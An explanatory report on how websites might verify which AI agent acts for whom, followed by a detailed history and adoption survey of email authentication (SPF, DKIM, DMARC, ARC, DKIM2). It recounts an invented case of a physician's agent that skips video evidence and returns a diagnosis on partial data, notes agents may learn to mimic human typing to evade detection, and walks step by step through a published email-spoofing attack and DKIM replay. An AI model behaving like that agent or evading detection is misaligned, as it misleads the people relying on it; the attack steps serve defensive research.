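# Authenticating which AI agent acts for whom on an open network

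## What does it mean to know which agent acts for whom?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act on other parties' computer systems towards a goal someone gave it. Agents search, fill in forms, book and buy on websites whose owners have no arrangement with the company behind the agent. Agent authentication is meant to let those websites check who runs the agent, who it is acting for, and what that person agreed to.

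Automated traffic creates the need to know which agent acts for whom. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of what reaches those sites is now automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. These agents act for millions of people, but the servers see only intermediaries, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026).

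### One errand and four parties

Ana wants to travel by train. She asks an agent run by a company at courier.example to buy a refundable ticket for under 200 euros from rail.example, and to do it by Friday at 18:00, when her permission lapses. The agent hands the search for seats to a second agent, at seats.example, and then goes to rail.example to buy. (The internet's naming rules reserve addresses ending in .example for illustrations, so none of these companies exists.)

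Ana is the user, or the "principal" in legal and security writing. The software she instructs is the agent. The company at courier.example is the operator, which runs the agent and holds its cryptographic keys. The site is rail.example, which receives a request and must decide what to do with it.

Technical descriptions often list only three of these. When Cloudflare proposed a way for agents to sign their requests in May 2025, it named a user, an agent and an "origin", meaning the site. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, lists the same three. Both leave out the operator, although it owns the signing key and is the party a site could bill, block or sue. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that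 the agent has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it.

### Five questions, and why one answer does not supply the next

When the request arrives, rail.example might want to know any of the following:

1. Is this software, or a person at a keyboard?
2. Who runs it?
3. For whom does it act?
4. What did that person allow?
5. Who answers if it goes wrong?

Engineers distinguish authentication, which checks who a party is, from authorisation, which decides what it may do. Other writers divide these checks differently. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) says third parties should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions it needs. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, gives a longer list. It separates what the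 user allowed from whether a particular request stays within those limits, and adds how to stop the agent and put things right.

Telling software from people is the easiest of these to test in a laboratory. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. They tested seven browsing agents on it, with about 1,000 runs each, along with 56 students. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A classifier trained on such behaviour recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in sorting agents, crawlers and humans, but its human traffic came only from the authors' own laptop, a narrow sample. Wang and colleagues also concede that agents may learn to type and scroll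 more like people.

But even a perfect detector would identify only the product. Two of the seven agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source programs that anyone can run, so recognising the program doesn't reveal who is running it.

Suppose rail.example establishes that the request came from courier.example. This is roughly what Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme that Meunier and Major describe, aims to provide. A valid signature proves that the signer held a key published at a certain web address. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it does not show that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request, and their draft puts user authentication and delegation out of scope. The company at courier.example may serve a million customers, and the same key would sign both Ana's errand and one that nobody asked for. Reyzelman (2026) likewise argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity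 layer now being built can establish who is making a request, but not whether to grant it.

If the agent logs in to Ana's customer account, rail.example knows whose account it is but not what she told the agent to do. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 340 euros, the site can't tell that she wanted a different one. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, and to stop treating it as proof that a human performed the action.

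A site can sometimes learn what an agent may do without learning whom it acts for. After a round of standards meetings, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that establishing an agent's authority for an action does not necessarily require the identity of the person who gave it. For a prepaid ticket with no name on it, rail.example could in principle check the limit of 200 euros without learning that the agent acts for Ana.

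Even if the permission is perfectly clear, the agent might exceed it by buying a ticket for 240 euros. Flanagan raises the same case, an agent that exceeds a travel budget, and leaves open who is responsible. It could be Ana, who chose the agent, or courier.example, which ran it. It could also be seats.example, if that company returned a wrong fare, or rail.example, if it could have read the limit and did not. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They also explain why checking credentials before granting access cannot remove the problem. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a sound credential, which establishes the agent's identity, does not guarantee what the agent will do next. A record of Ana's permission would be useful evidence in a dispute, but someone would still have to decide who is responsible.

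### Strangers on an open network

Most of this is manageable inside one company, which knows its staff, registers its software and controls both ends of every connection. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, concludes that existing authorisation standards work well within a single domain of trust like this. They may fall short once an agent crosses from one organisation to another. Two firms with a contract can handle this by exchanging keys in advance.

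On an open network, strangers deal with each other without prior contract or central admission. Email and the web are open in this sense, since anyone can register a name and offer a service, and anyone can use it. Meunier and Major require their design to work without a pre-established relationship, which rules out passwords agreed beforehand and registration at each site. An agent that had to register separately with every railway and hotel would in practice deal mostly with the large ones. First contact is the hard case, because the site has no history with the agent and, as South notes, the user may not have known a minute earlier that the service existed.

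Sites have long relied on two identifiers that require no prior arrangement with the visitor, and both are weak. The older one is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. Anyone can copy it. It also often doesn't distinguish honest agents from ordinary browsers, because many agents run a copy of Chrome and need pages to treat them as Chrome. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used marker strings on test websites to trace which visitors supplied content to which chatbots. Some scrapers used generic names, and the visitor that supplied Anthropic's Claude was Bravebot, a search company's crawler, so a site that blocked only crawlers bearing Anthropic's name would have missed it.

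The other identifier is the network (IP) address from which a request comes. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, reports that hundreds or even thousands of people may share a single IPv4 address (the older, scarcer kind), because internet providers put many subscribers behind one address. A site that restricts an address because of one user's behaviour therefore restricts everyone else who shares it. On Cloudflare's network, these provider-shared addresses ran into rate limits three times as often as others, although their traffic had a lower average share of bots (7% against 13.1%). This most affects users in Africa and parts of Asia, where addresses are scarcest. When agents run in rented data centres, the cloud company owns the addresses and may reassign them. A business's published list of its agents' addresses therefore goes out of date, and little in the list ties an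 address to the business currently renting it.

### Signatures, domain names and tokens

The proposed replacements use three older tools.

A public-key signature uses two matching keys, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder publishes. A program uses the private key and a message to compute a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one letter of the message changes. Computing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible. Signatures suit strangers better than passwords because rail.example can check a signature without being able to forge one. A valid signature does not, however, show who holds the private key.

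Domain names fill part of that gap. A name such as courier.example has one registered holder at a time, and any computer can look it up in a public directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). The holder decides what the domain's entries in this directory, called records, contain. They can give the address of the domain's server or hold a line of text, such as a public key. An operator can also publish its keys in a file on the domain's web server. Either way, a signature that matches a key found at courier.example connects the request to whoever controls that domain. It does not show that they are honest, and registering a new domain is cheap.

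A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program shows to a service to prove it has permission to do something. OAuth, the common standard for giving a program access to part of an account on another service, works by issuing tokens. Many are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from whoever presents them. A thief can therefore use a stolen token, and a short lifetime limits the damage. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for swapping one token for another, includes an example in which the new token lasts one minute. For Ana's errand, a token could in principle permit the purchase of one refundable ticket under 200 euros, until Friday at 18:00, and rail.example could reject the 240-euro fare by itself.

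### Delegation and impersonation

Ana can lend her authority in two ways. The first is impersonation, where she lets the agent use her own login and, as far as rail.example can tell, it is dealing with Ana herself. The second is delegation, where she gives the agent limited authority in a form that identifies them both, so rail.example can tell that courier.example's agent is acting for her. Jones and colleagues make the same distinction, with the agent keeping its own identity only under delegation.

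Impersonation does not determine how much power the agent gets, since Jones and colleagues allow it to be limited in scope, in time or even to a single use. But the site cannot distinguish the agent from Ana, so it cannot offer the agent a narrower set of actions or tell afterwards which of them acted. South and colleagues illustrate the harm with an invented medical case. A physician's agent that can read only text logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician who can watch the specialist's video assessment in the file. The agent skips the video, adds a stock caveat that everyone overlooks, and returns a diagnosis based on part of the evidence.

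Impersonation is still common because it needs no cooperation from the site. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, even internally. The rest run them on shared keys or credentials made for humans.

### Where the agent runs

How much rail.example can learn also depends on where the agent runs. If courier.example hosts the agent on its own machines, it can sign the agent's requests with a key that never leaves them. This is the easy case, and OpenAI had already begun signing its browsing agent's requests this way when Cloudflare published its 2025 proposal.

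An agent inside Ana's own browser is much harder to detect. Claude for Chrome is an extension of this kind, and ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent built in. The request leaves from Ana's home connection and carries her cookies, the small files that keep her logged in, so the agent impersonates her by default. The software's maker could put a signing key in every copy, but a key on millions of laptops is hard to keep secret. South judged it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest this is slightly less difficult for current agents on a site that records every mouse movement, but detecting the agent doesn't show what Ana allowed it to do.

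When the subagent seats.example asks rail.example about free seats, it can honestly sign as seats.example, a company Ana has never heard of. Nothing in that signature links the request to courier.example or to her. This hardly matters for a timetable search, since anyone may look at a timetable, but it matters once the subagent can spend money. South argues that the service at the end of such a chain must be able to verify the whole path back to the user, with permissions that narrow at each step. In Ana's case, seats.example should receive permission to search but not to pay.

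### Why email and web certificates are a fair comparison

Email and the web faced part of this problem decades ago. A mail server accepts messages from servers it has never dealt with, and a browser opens online shops it has never visited. Both systems began with almost no check on who was at the other end. Engineers later added checks tied to domain names, but no one ran the whole network, so they had to persuade independent operators to adopt them. The histories of email and the web provide evidence on how long adoption takes, what forces it and how attackers get around the checks, while agent schemes are still too new to provide such evidence.

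Email is the closer match in one respect, because the arriving party proves its name, as an agent at rail.example would have to. With an ordinary web certificate, the shop instead proves its name to the visitor. Both systems prove control of a domain. A mail server can establish that courier.example sent a message, and a browser can establish that it has reached rail.example, but neither check covers Ana's 200 euros, her refund condition or her Friday deadline.

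## How does email prove which domain sent a message?

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which lets the sending server name anyone as the sender. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues point out in *Forward Pass*, a 2023 study of email forwarding, that SMTP provides no way to tell whether a message with the US Secretary of State's address on it is genuine or forged.

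Since the early 2000s, mail operators have added three domain-based checks on top of SMTP, known as SPF, DKIM and DMARC. PGP, the best-known scheme for authenticating individual senders, has remained niche, partly because nobody found a workable way to tie people to keys on a large scale.

### One message, three checks

An email carries two sender addresses because SMTP's designers modelled it on paper post. The envelope sender is the return address, where servers send undeliverable mail. The From line is part of the letter inside and is the address the reader sees. The two can differ for good reasons, for instance when a company collects undeliverable mail at a separate address.

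Suppose rail.example emails a ticket to Ana, who has her mailbox at inbox.example:

```
Envelope sender:     bounces@mail.rail.example
Envelope recipient:  ana@inbox.example

From:            tickets@rail.example
To:              ana@inbox.example
Subject:         Your ticket for Friday
DKIM-Signature:  d=rail.example; s=autumn; (signature)
```

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the server that sends a message. The railway publishes a DNS record listing the network addresses allowed to send mail for mail.rail.example. When the message arrives, inbox.example looks up the list for the domain in the envelope sender and checks whether the connecting server's address is on it. If it is, SPF passes, regardless of what the From line contains.

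DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message itself. Before sending it, the railway's server signs the body and selected headers with a private key. The server attaches the signature in a header that names the signing domain (rail.example) and the key (autumn). The receiving server fetches the matching public key from autumn._domainkey.rail.example in DNS and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed the departure time in transit, verification fails.

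Neither SPF nor DKIM stops a forger who owns a domain. The owner of crook.example can publish an SPF list for that domain, sign the message with its key and put tickets@rail.example on the From line. Both checks pass, and Ana sees the railway's address.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by requiring that the visible name match a verified one. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current specification, call the match alignment. A message passes DMARC if at least one of these holds:

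- SPF passes, and the envelope sender's domain aligns with the From domain.
- A DKIM signature is valid, and its signing domain aligns with the From domain.

The railway's message meets both conditions and the forgery meets neither. By default, two domains align if they belong to the same organisation, so mail.rail.example aligns with rail.example. The railway can demand an exact match, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find the looser rule sufficient. Under the 2026 specification, a receiver searches upwards through DNS for DMARC records to find where one organisation's names begin. Comparing the last two parts of each name wouldn't work, since two unrelated shops may both have names ending in .co.uk.

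According to Herr and Levine, a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain in that message. It doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so inbox.example can confirm that the message is from rail.example but not that the ticket office wrote it. It also doesn't catch a lookalike domain such as rai1.example, or a message that shows the display name "Rail Tickets" with some other address. Spammers can pass all three checks by using their own domain. Receivers therefore treat a domain that passes as a reliable name to which they can attach a reputation, and they judge the mail separately.

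### Policies and reports

The railway can also publish what it would like receivers to do with mail that fails. Its DMARC record, at _dmarc.rail.example, might read:

```
v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@rail.example
```

The p= entry has three values. With *none*, the owner expresses no preference about failing mail. With *quarantine*, the owner regards failing mail as suspicious, and receivers commonly put it in the spam folder. With *reject*, the owner regards every failure as a clear sign that someone is misusing the domain name. The receiver decides whether to follow the owner's request.

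The railway uses the rua= entry to ask receivers for aggregate reports, ideally daily, on all the mail they have seen with rail.example on the From line. It might learn from them that a forger is active, or that the firm it hired to send its newsletter never set up DKIM. Herr and Levine expect that a domain owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its legitimate mail passes. Receivers can also send reports on individual failures, but most refuse because such reports would expose people's correspondence.

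An agent's operator has nothing comparable by default. If strangers posed as courier.example's agent on hotel and railway sites, the company would learn of it only if a site complained.

### Why forwarding breaks the checks

Suppose Ana gave the railway an old university address, ana@alumni.example, which forwards to her mailbox. The message reaches inbox.example from the university's server, which isn't on the railway's SPF list, so SPF fails. The railway can't fix this by listing the university, because it doesn't know that Ana forwards her mail, or through whom. The DKIM signature is still valid if the university forwards the message unchanged, so DMARC passes too. If the railway relied on SPF alone, the message would fail DMARC, which is why Herr and Levine require any domain with a reject policy to sign with DKIM.

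Some forwarders avoid the SPF failure by putting their own address in the envelope. SPF then passes for alumni.example, but that domain doesn't align with the From line, so DMARC again depends on the signature. Liu and colleagues sent test messages through 16 email providers. Seven left the envelope sender alone, seven replaced it with their own address, and two, Microsoft's Outlook and the Hungarian service Freemail, copied the From address into the envelope.

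Mailing lists are harder because they change the message. Suppose Tom posts from his rail.example address to a passengers' list at lists.example. The list sends a copy to every subscriber, with its own address in the envelope. It also adds "[passengers]" to the subject and an unsubscribe footer to the body, and these edits invalidate rail.example's signature. The list may add its own signature, but for lists.example. DMARC fails because neither check aligns with rail.example, the domain in Tom's From address.

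| What happened to the message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly | passes for the railway | passes for the railway | pass |
| Forwarded, same envelope sender | fails | passes for the railway | pass |
| Forwarded, new envelope sender | passes for the forwarder | passes for the railway | pass |
| Edited and re-sent by a list | passes for the list | passes only for the list | fail |
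| Edited by a list that also changes the From line | passes for the list | passes only for the list | pass, for the list |
| Forged by crook.example | passes for the forger | passes only for the forger | fail |

The edited list message and the forgery produce the same results because in both cases a server verified under its own name has sent a message with someone else's name on the From line. The list server did so at the request of Tom and the subscribers, while the forger's did so to steal from Ana, but the checks don't cover what anyone requested. DMARC could have allowed for lists if rail.example had some way to declare which outsiders may sign for it. Herr and Levine note that no such mechanism has gained general acceptance, and a railway would be unlikely to know every list its staff write to.

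### The mailing lists in 2014

The failures did limited damage while reject policies were mainly for companies that send bills and tickets. In 2014 Yahoo and AOL published reject policies for the domains that millions of people used for personal email, and many of those people belonged to mailing lists.

When a subscriber posted to a list from a Yahoo address, receivers that honoured Yahoo's policy rejected the list's copies. List software commonly treats repeated rejections as evidence that a subscriber's mailbox no longer works, and removes the subscriber. Herr and Levine describe this chain of events as a known consequence of reject policies. A person at another provider could be removed from a list because someone else had posted from a Yahoo address, though neither of them, nor the list's operator, had chosen the policy.

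Herr and Levine report that all mailing list software has since adopted some workaround that makes the From line align. Some lists put their own address there. Others convert each author's address into one at the list's domain, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, and replies can still reach the author. These messages pass DMARC, but only for the list's domain, so the subscriber's provider can no longer verify who wrote the post and has to rely on the list to have checked.

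For that reason, the workaround can also help a forger. Liu and colleagues found that a forged message sent through Gaggle, a list service that rewrites the From line, could reach subscribers as authenticated mail from the list, no matter which domain the forger had put in the original From line.

The IETF published DMARC in 2015 as an informational document, not a standard. In May 2026, the RFC Editor (2026), which publishes the IETF's documents, announced Herr and Levine's DMARC specification, RFC 9989, as a proposed standard. Two companions, RFC 9990 on aggregate reports and RFC 9991 on failure reports, joined the standards track at the same time.

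The new standard advises against what Yahoo and AOL did. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a *reject* policy. If they want to anyway, they should first spend at least a month on *none*, then just as long on *quarantine*, and study the effects. Receivers must not reject a message solely because of the sender's *reject* policy. Without other evidence, they must treat the policy as *quarantine*.

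Herr and Levine don't expect this to work. They write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, that few organisations consider how their policies affect it, and that their own advice is unlikely to change either practice. That seems realistic, because the large mailbox providers gained protection against forgery while list operators and subscribers had most of the resulting problems. A standard published twelve years later gives the providers little new reason to change their policies.

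### Shared servers

SPF dates from when organisations usually ran their own mail servers. Many organisations now rent email from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and their SPF records authorise servers that thousands of other customers also use. All 16 providers in *Forward Pass* shared servers in this way. SPF doesn't stop one customer from putting another customer's address on the From line, so the provider must prevent it.

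Liu and colleagues got around that restriction by forwarding. One of their attacks, which they tested on accounts of their own, delivered a message from a fictitious bush@state.gov to a Gmail inbox:

1. The attacker opens an Outlook account, marks state.gov as a trusted sender, and sets the account to forward everything to the victim's Gmail address. Outlook doesn't ask the victim to agree.
2. From an unrelated server, the attacker sends this account a message with bush@state.gov on the From line. The message fails DMARC, and state.gov has a reject policy. But Outlook only quarantines such mail, and the trusted-sender setting overrides the quarantine.
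3. Outlook forwards the message from its own servers and copies the From address into the envelope.
4. Gmail looks up state.gov's SPF record and finds Outlook's servers on it, because the State Department uses them for its real mail. SPF passes, the domains align, and DMARC passes. Gmail shows no warning.

Attackers could use this method to impersonate tens of thousands of popular domains, including those of US security agencies, banks and newspapers, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. Each of Outlook's choices is defensible on its own, and a provider that permits unverified forwarding is not harmed by it, because the forged mail goes to other providers' customers. In UC San Diego's account of the work (2023), the first author, Alex Liu, says that short-term measures would reduce the exposure but that a full repair would mean rebuilding four decades' worth of systems.

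Careless SPF records add to the problem. Herr and Levine say that because receivers long enforced SPF loosely, many domain owners published records covering very large ranges of network addresses. Any sender within such a range can pass the SPF check. The working group that wrote the standard debated dropping SPF from DMARC but reached no consensus.

DKIM has also failed on shared services. Apple's iCloud, Hushmail and Runbox hold the signing keys of the domains they host, and Liu and colleagues found that all three used those keys to add valid signatures to forwarded mail forged to look as if it came from those domains.

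### ARC and the problem of whom to believe

Forwarding can destroy the evidence of which domain sent a message. The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF approved as an experimental protocol in 2019, lets the forwarder record what that evidence was before it is lost.

When Tom's post arrives, lists.example runs the usual checks, and DMARC passes. It records that result in a new header, edits the message, and signs the edited version. It then adds another signature covering this record and those of any earlier forwarders. When inbox.example receives the message, the railway's signature no longer verifies, but the chain of records is intact and includes lists.example's report that the signature was valid when the post reached it.

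But crook.example can produce an equally intact chain. It can invent a message from Tom, add a header claiming that the message passed DMARC on arrival, and sign both. The valid signatures prove only that crook.example made the claim. ARC gives inbox.example no reason to believe the claim and let it override a DMARC failure. ARC's designers knew this and left each receiver to decide whom to trust.

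Receivers never found a good way to decide which forwarders to trust. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, report that ARC was useful inside single organisations, where one party already controlled every server along the route. On the open internet, each receiver would have needed a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and after ten years of trials nobody had built one that worked at that scale. Even the early adopters fell back on allow lists of intermediaries they trusted. A small university or a volunteer-run mailing list is unlikely to get onto every receiver's allow list. Liu and colleagues report that Gmail was already doing something similar without ARC. It delivered mail that had failed both SPF and DMARC if the mail came through Gmail or Outlook, unless the sender's policy was reject.

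Adams and Levine summarise the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust". Their draft, which the IETF's DMARC working group took up in April 2026, recommends that operators stop deploying ARC between organisations and that the IETF reclassify it as historic. One objection on the group's mailing list was that ARC's problem was more a lack of guidance than a lack of merit. It added that forwarders are less of an unknown than the draft suggests, since somebody has to set up each forwarding rule and the recipient usually has to consent. The objection has some force, because Ana knows that she forwards her mail from alumni.example and could in principle tell inbox.example so, although ARC has no step for her to do this.

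A second weakness was that an ARC signature showed that lists.example had handled the message, but not what it had changed. A receiver could not tell whether the list had added a footer or changed a bank account number.

### Replay

A DKIM signature covers the message but not the SMTP envelope, so it remains valid when the message is forwarded, no matter who delivers or receives it. Attackers exploit this in DKIM replay.

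A spammer opens an account at a reputable provider and sends one advertisement or fraudulent message to another mailbox they control. The provider signs it, as it signs all outgoing mail. The spammer can then send a million exact copies from any server, all with the provider's genuine signature. SPF fails or doesn't align, but every copy passes DMARC because the DKIM signature is valid and its domain matches the one in the From line. The provider's limits on how much each account may send don't help, since the provider sent only one message.

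Each copy looks like an ordinary forwarded message to the receiver, because technically it is one. A stricter SPF rule would block the spammer's copies, but it would also block mail forwarded by Ana's old university. The provider can't easily revoke its signature either, because removing the public key from DNS would also invalidate the signatures on all legitimate messages still in transit that were signed with the same key.

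Agents' requests could raise a similar problem. If courier.example signed a request without naming the site it was for, anyone who obtained the signed request might present it to another site.

### DKIM2

Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), who work at Yahoo, Google and the mail provider Fastmail, propose a successor to DKIM that addresses forwarding, editing and replay together. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* has every server that signs a message include the envelope sender and recipient in what it signs. Each forwarder normally adds another signature, and the envelopes must connect from one signature to the next.

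The first signature on Tom's post, by rail.example, records that the message went to passengers@lists.example. The second, by lists.example, records that it went from there to ana@inbox.example. When the message arrives, inbox.example checks that the latest recorded envelope matches the one it has just received, and that each forwarder's domain matches an address the previous server sent the message to.

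The list must also declare its edits in a form that a program can reverse, which the draft calls a recipe. If Tom wrote twelve lines and the list added a two-line footer, the recipe for the body is "copy lines 1 to 12", and the recipe for the subject contains the original text. inbox.example applies the recipe to recover the post as Tom sent it, then verifies the railway's signature on the recovered post. The list no longer needs to replace Tom's address on the From line, since the railway's signature still supports it.

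Some services can't or won't provide a way to reconstruct the original body. They may declare that the earlier version is unrecoverable, but the message then no longer counts as fully verified. The receiver must decide whether to accept it anyway, perhaps because of a contract with the service.

Replay becomes harder. If the spammer's signed message names a mailbox at crook.example as its recipient, copies addressed to Ana fail the envelope check. The spammer can still make a valid chain by adding a signature as crook.example and recording Ana as the next recipient, but the chain then names crook.example, so receivers can blame that domain for the abuse instead of the provider's. Servers that send one message on to several addresses must also set an "exploded" flag. A spammer could omit it, but many copies of the same message without the flag would look suspicious. Signatures older than 14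 days no longer count, so receivers need to remember only two weeks of mail to spot repeats.

DKIM2 still requires receivers to rely on reputation, the requirement that defeated ARC. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass doesn't show whether the recipient will want the message or whether the declared edits are benign. A mailing list that inserted a fraudulent link and declared it correctly would pass. Unlike with ARC, however, the receiver can see the link and who added it, and can judge the original message without it. That may well be enough for the edits lists usually make, because a program can recognise a harmless footer without knowing anything about the list.

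As of November 2026, DKIM2 is still a draft. Its ninth revision as a working-group document is dated 1 November, and a companion deployment guide, Herr's *DKIM2 Best Practices* (2026), reached its first version in June. DKIM2 is designed for gradual adoption. It uses the same keys in the same DNS locations as DKIM, and a message can carry both kinds of signature, so rail.example could begin signing with DKIM2 while most receivers still check only DKIM.

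## How widely was email authentication adopted, and whom did it favour?

DKIM2 will need many domain owners and mail operators to adopt it, as its predecessors did. Of those, DMARC's adoption is the easiest to track, because domains publish their DMARC policies at a predictable place in DNS, where anyone can count them.

DMARC spread slowly at first. Measurements from before 2019 found it on fewer than 5% of domains, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues report in *From Matrix to Metrics* (2026). In July 2026, 458,467 of the million most popular domains published a DMARC record, according to Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, which uses daily DNS data from the Dutch measurement project OpenINTEL. Of those, 46.9% enforced it, meaning that they asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. These roughly 215,000 domains made up a little over a fifth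 of the million.

### Why the surveys disagree

Companies that sell DMARC tools publish their own surveys. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers roughly the top 100,000 domains, EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million. The DMARC adoption rates they report range from 30% to 58%.

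| Survey | Domains covered | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55% | 47% | 26% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58% | 64% | 37% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million | 46% | 47% | 22% |
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 52% | 44% | 23% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 42% | 13% |

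The figures in the publishing column differ mainly because some surveys go further down the popularity ranking than others. DMARCguard found DMARC on 62.5% of the top 10,000 domains, twice its rate for the full list. EasyDMARC's figure is higher than Berezin's even though EasyDMARC's list is longer, possibly because it ranks domains by visitor traffic and so covers different ones.

The choice of denominator also changes the adoption rate within a single survey. Only about 659,000 of Berezin's million domains name a server for incoming mail, and dividing the same number of records by that figure could put adoption at 70%. But a forger can also use a domain that never handles mail, which is a good reason to include the other 341,000.

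The gap between 47% and 64% enforcement in the top 100,000 is harder to explain. Länge and colleagues define enforcement more strictly and don't count a *reject* policy if the owner exempts subdomains, but that exclusion removes only 1.4% of the domains they scanned. Chenard's scan came 16 months later, but enforcement was growing far too slowly to explain the rest.

Counts that don't track a fixed list of domains are even less reliable. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) describes surges of up to millions of records that mostly vanished within months. Some surges came from registrars that published a policy for every domain they managed. Others came from a single wildcard record that covered tens of thousands of names, including names of routers and network switches.

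### Eight months of daily scans

Länge and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, fetched the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. They sorted each valid record by what it asks receivers to do with forged mail:

- nothing
- quarantine or reject only some of it
- at least quarantine all of it
- reject all of it

They then split each group by whether the owner had asked for reports, which makes eight categories.

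The classification catches settings that look strict and aren't. If rail.example has a *reject* policy but sets *none* for its subdomains, a forger can write from refunds.rail.example, which need not even exist. An owner could also apply a policy to, say, half of failing mail, and an attacker could get round that by sending more of it. (The 2026 standard drops the percentage setting, as Jones (2025) notes in *Summary of Changes in DMARCbis*.)

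Between April and December 2025, the share of the 100,000 domains with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. In April, 51.2% of valid records specified no action against mail that failed the check. The share of all domains in the strongest category, *reject* with reports, rose from 13.1% to 14.8% by December. Nearly nine in ten domains stayed in the same category throughout.

Of the 4,069 domains that published a first valid record during the study, 63% started with one that specified no action. About half of these also requested reports, the starting point Länge and colleagues recommend. The other half did not request reports, so their owners would learn nothing from publishing the record.

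Some owners tried enforcement and then abandoned it. In 344 cases, a domain with no record published one asking receivers to quarantine or reject forged mail, then removed it. Länge and colleagues suspect that too much legitimate mail had failed authentication, but DNS data can't confirm this because a record doesn't show why an owner chose it or whether receivers follow it.

### A minimum set by the mailbox providers

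In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users. Yahoo's rules took effect in February 2024. Google began phasing in its rules that month but delayed the DMARC requirement until at least June. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail service in May 2025.

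Under these rules a bulk sender must use SPF and DKIM, and at least one of them must align with the From line. It must also publish a DMARC record, but a policy of *none* is enough. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* recommends *reject* without requiring it.

Berezin sees a jump in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived. EasyDMARC's figures fit that, since 29.1% of its domains had valid records in 2023 and 47.7% had them in 2025. Microsoft's rules seem to have had little further effect. They took effect one month into the study by Länge and colleagues, who found steady growth and no sudden jump, perhaps because most large senders had already complied with Google's rules.

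Many domain owners did the minimum. About 90,700 domains in Berezin's July snapshot publish a record that contains only the version number and a policy of *none*. Such a record requests no reports, so it can't help the owner prepare for a stricter policy. Berezin's earlier article, *The state of email infrastructure* (2026), calls this "compliance theater" and suggests that registrars' setup wizards generate many of the records.

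Berezin also says such a record protects nobody, which is slightly too strong. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail may reject bulk mail or send it to spam if the From line doesn't align, regardless of the domain's policy, though forwarded and mailing-list messages are exempt. A mass forgery of rail.example could therefore fail at Gmail even if the railway's policy is *none*. But that would be Google's decision, and the railway can't count on other receivers to do the same.

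Governments have pushed adoption further within their own domains. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports more than 95% adoption after mandates in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, against roughly 12% in Chile, where the advice is voluntary. The Chilean figure is an estimate based on a vendor's study. DMARCguard, however, found DMARC on only 76.4% of .gov domains, compared with 84.0% of the .edu domains used by American universities. The US mandate binds federal agencies, but .gov also includes states and towns, which may explain the lower figure. The universities' rate suggests that a competent IT department can matter as much as a government mandate. Few universities use *reject*, though, which DMARCguard attributes to alumni forwarding, the arrangement that lets Ana receive mail at her old university address.

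Large companies are well ahead of smaller ones. EasyDMARC found valid DMARC records at 95% of the Fortune 500, and more than 80% of those companies enforced them. Among the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing American firms, more than half still had a policy of *none*. Smaller organisations in older industries can be further behind. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) found that 60% of the 129 organisations it examined had no enforced policy.

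### Fewer organisations run their own mail servers

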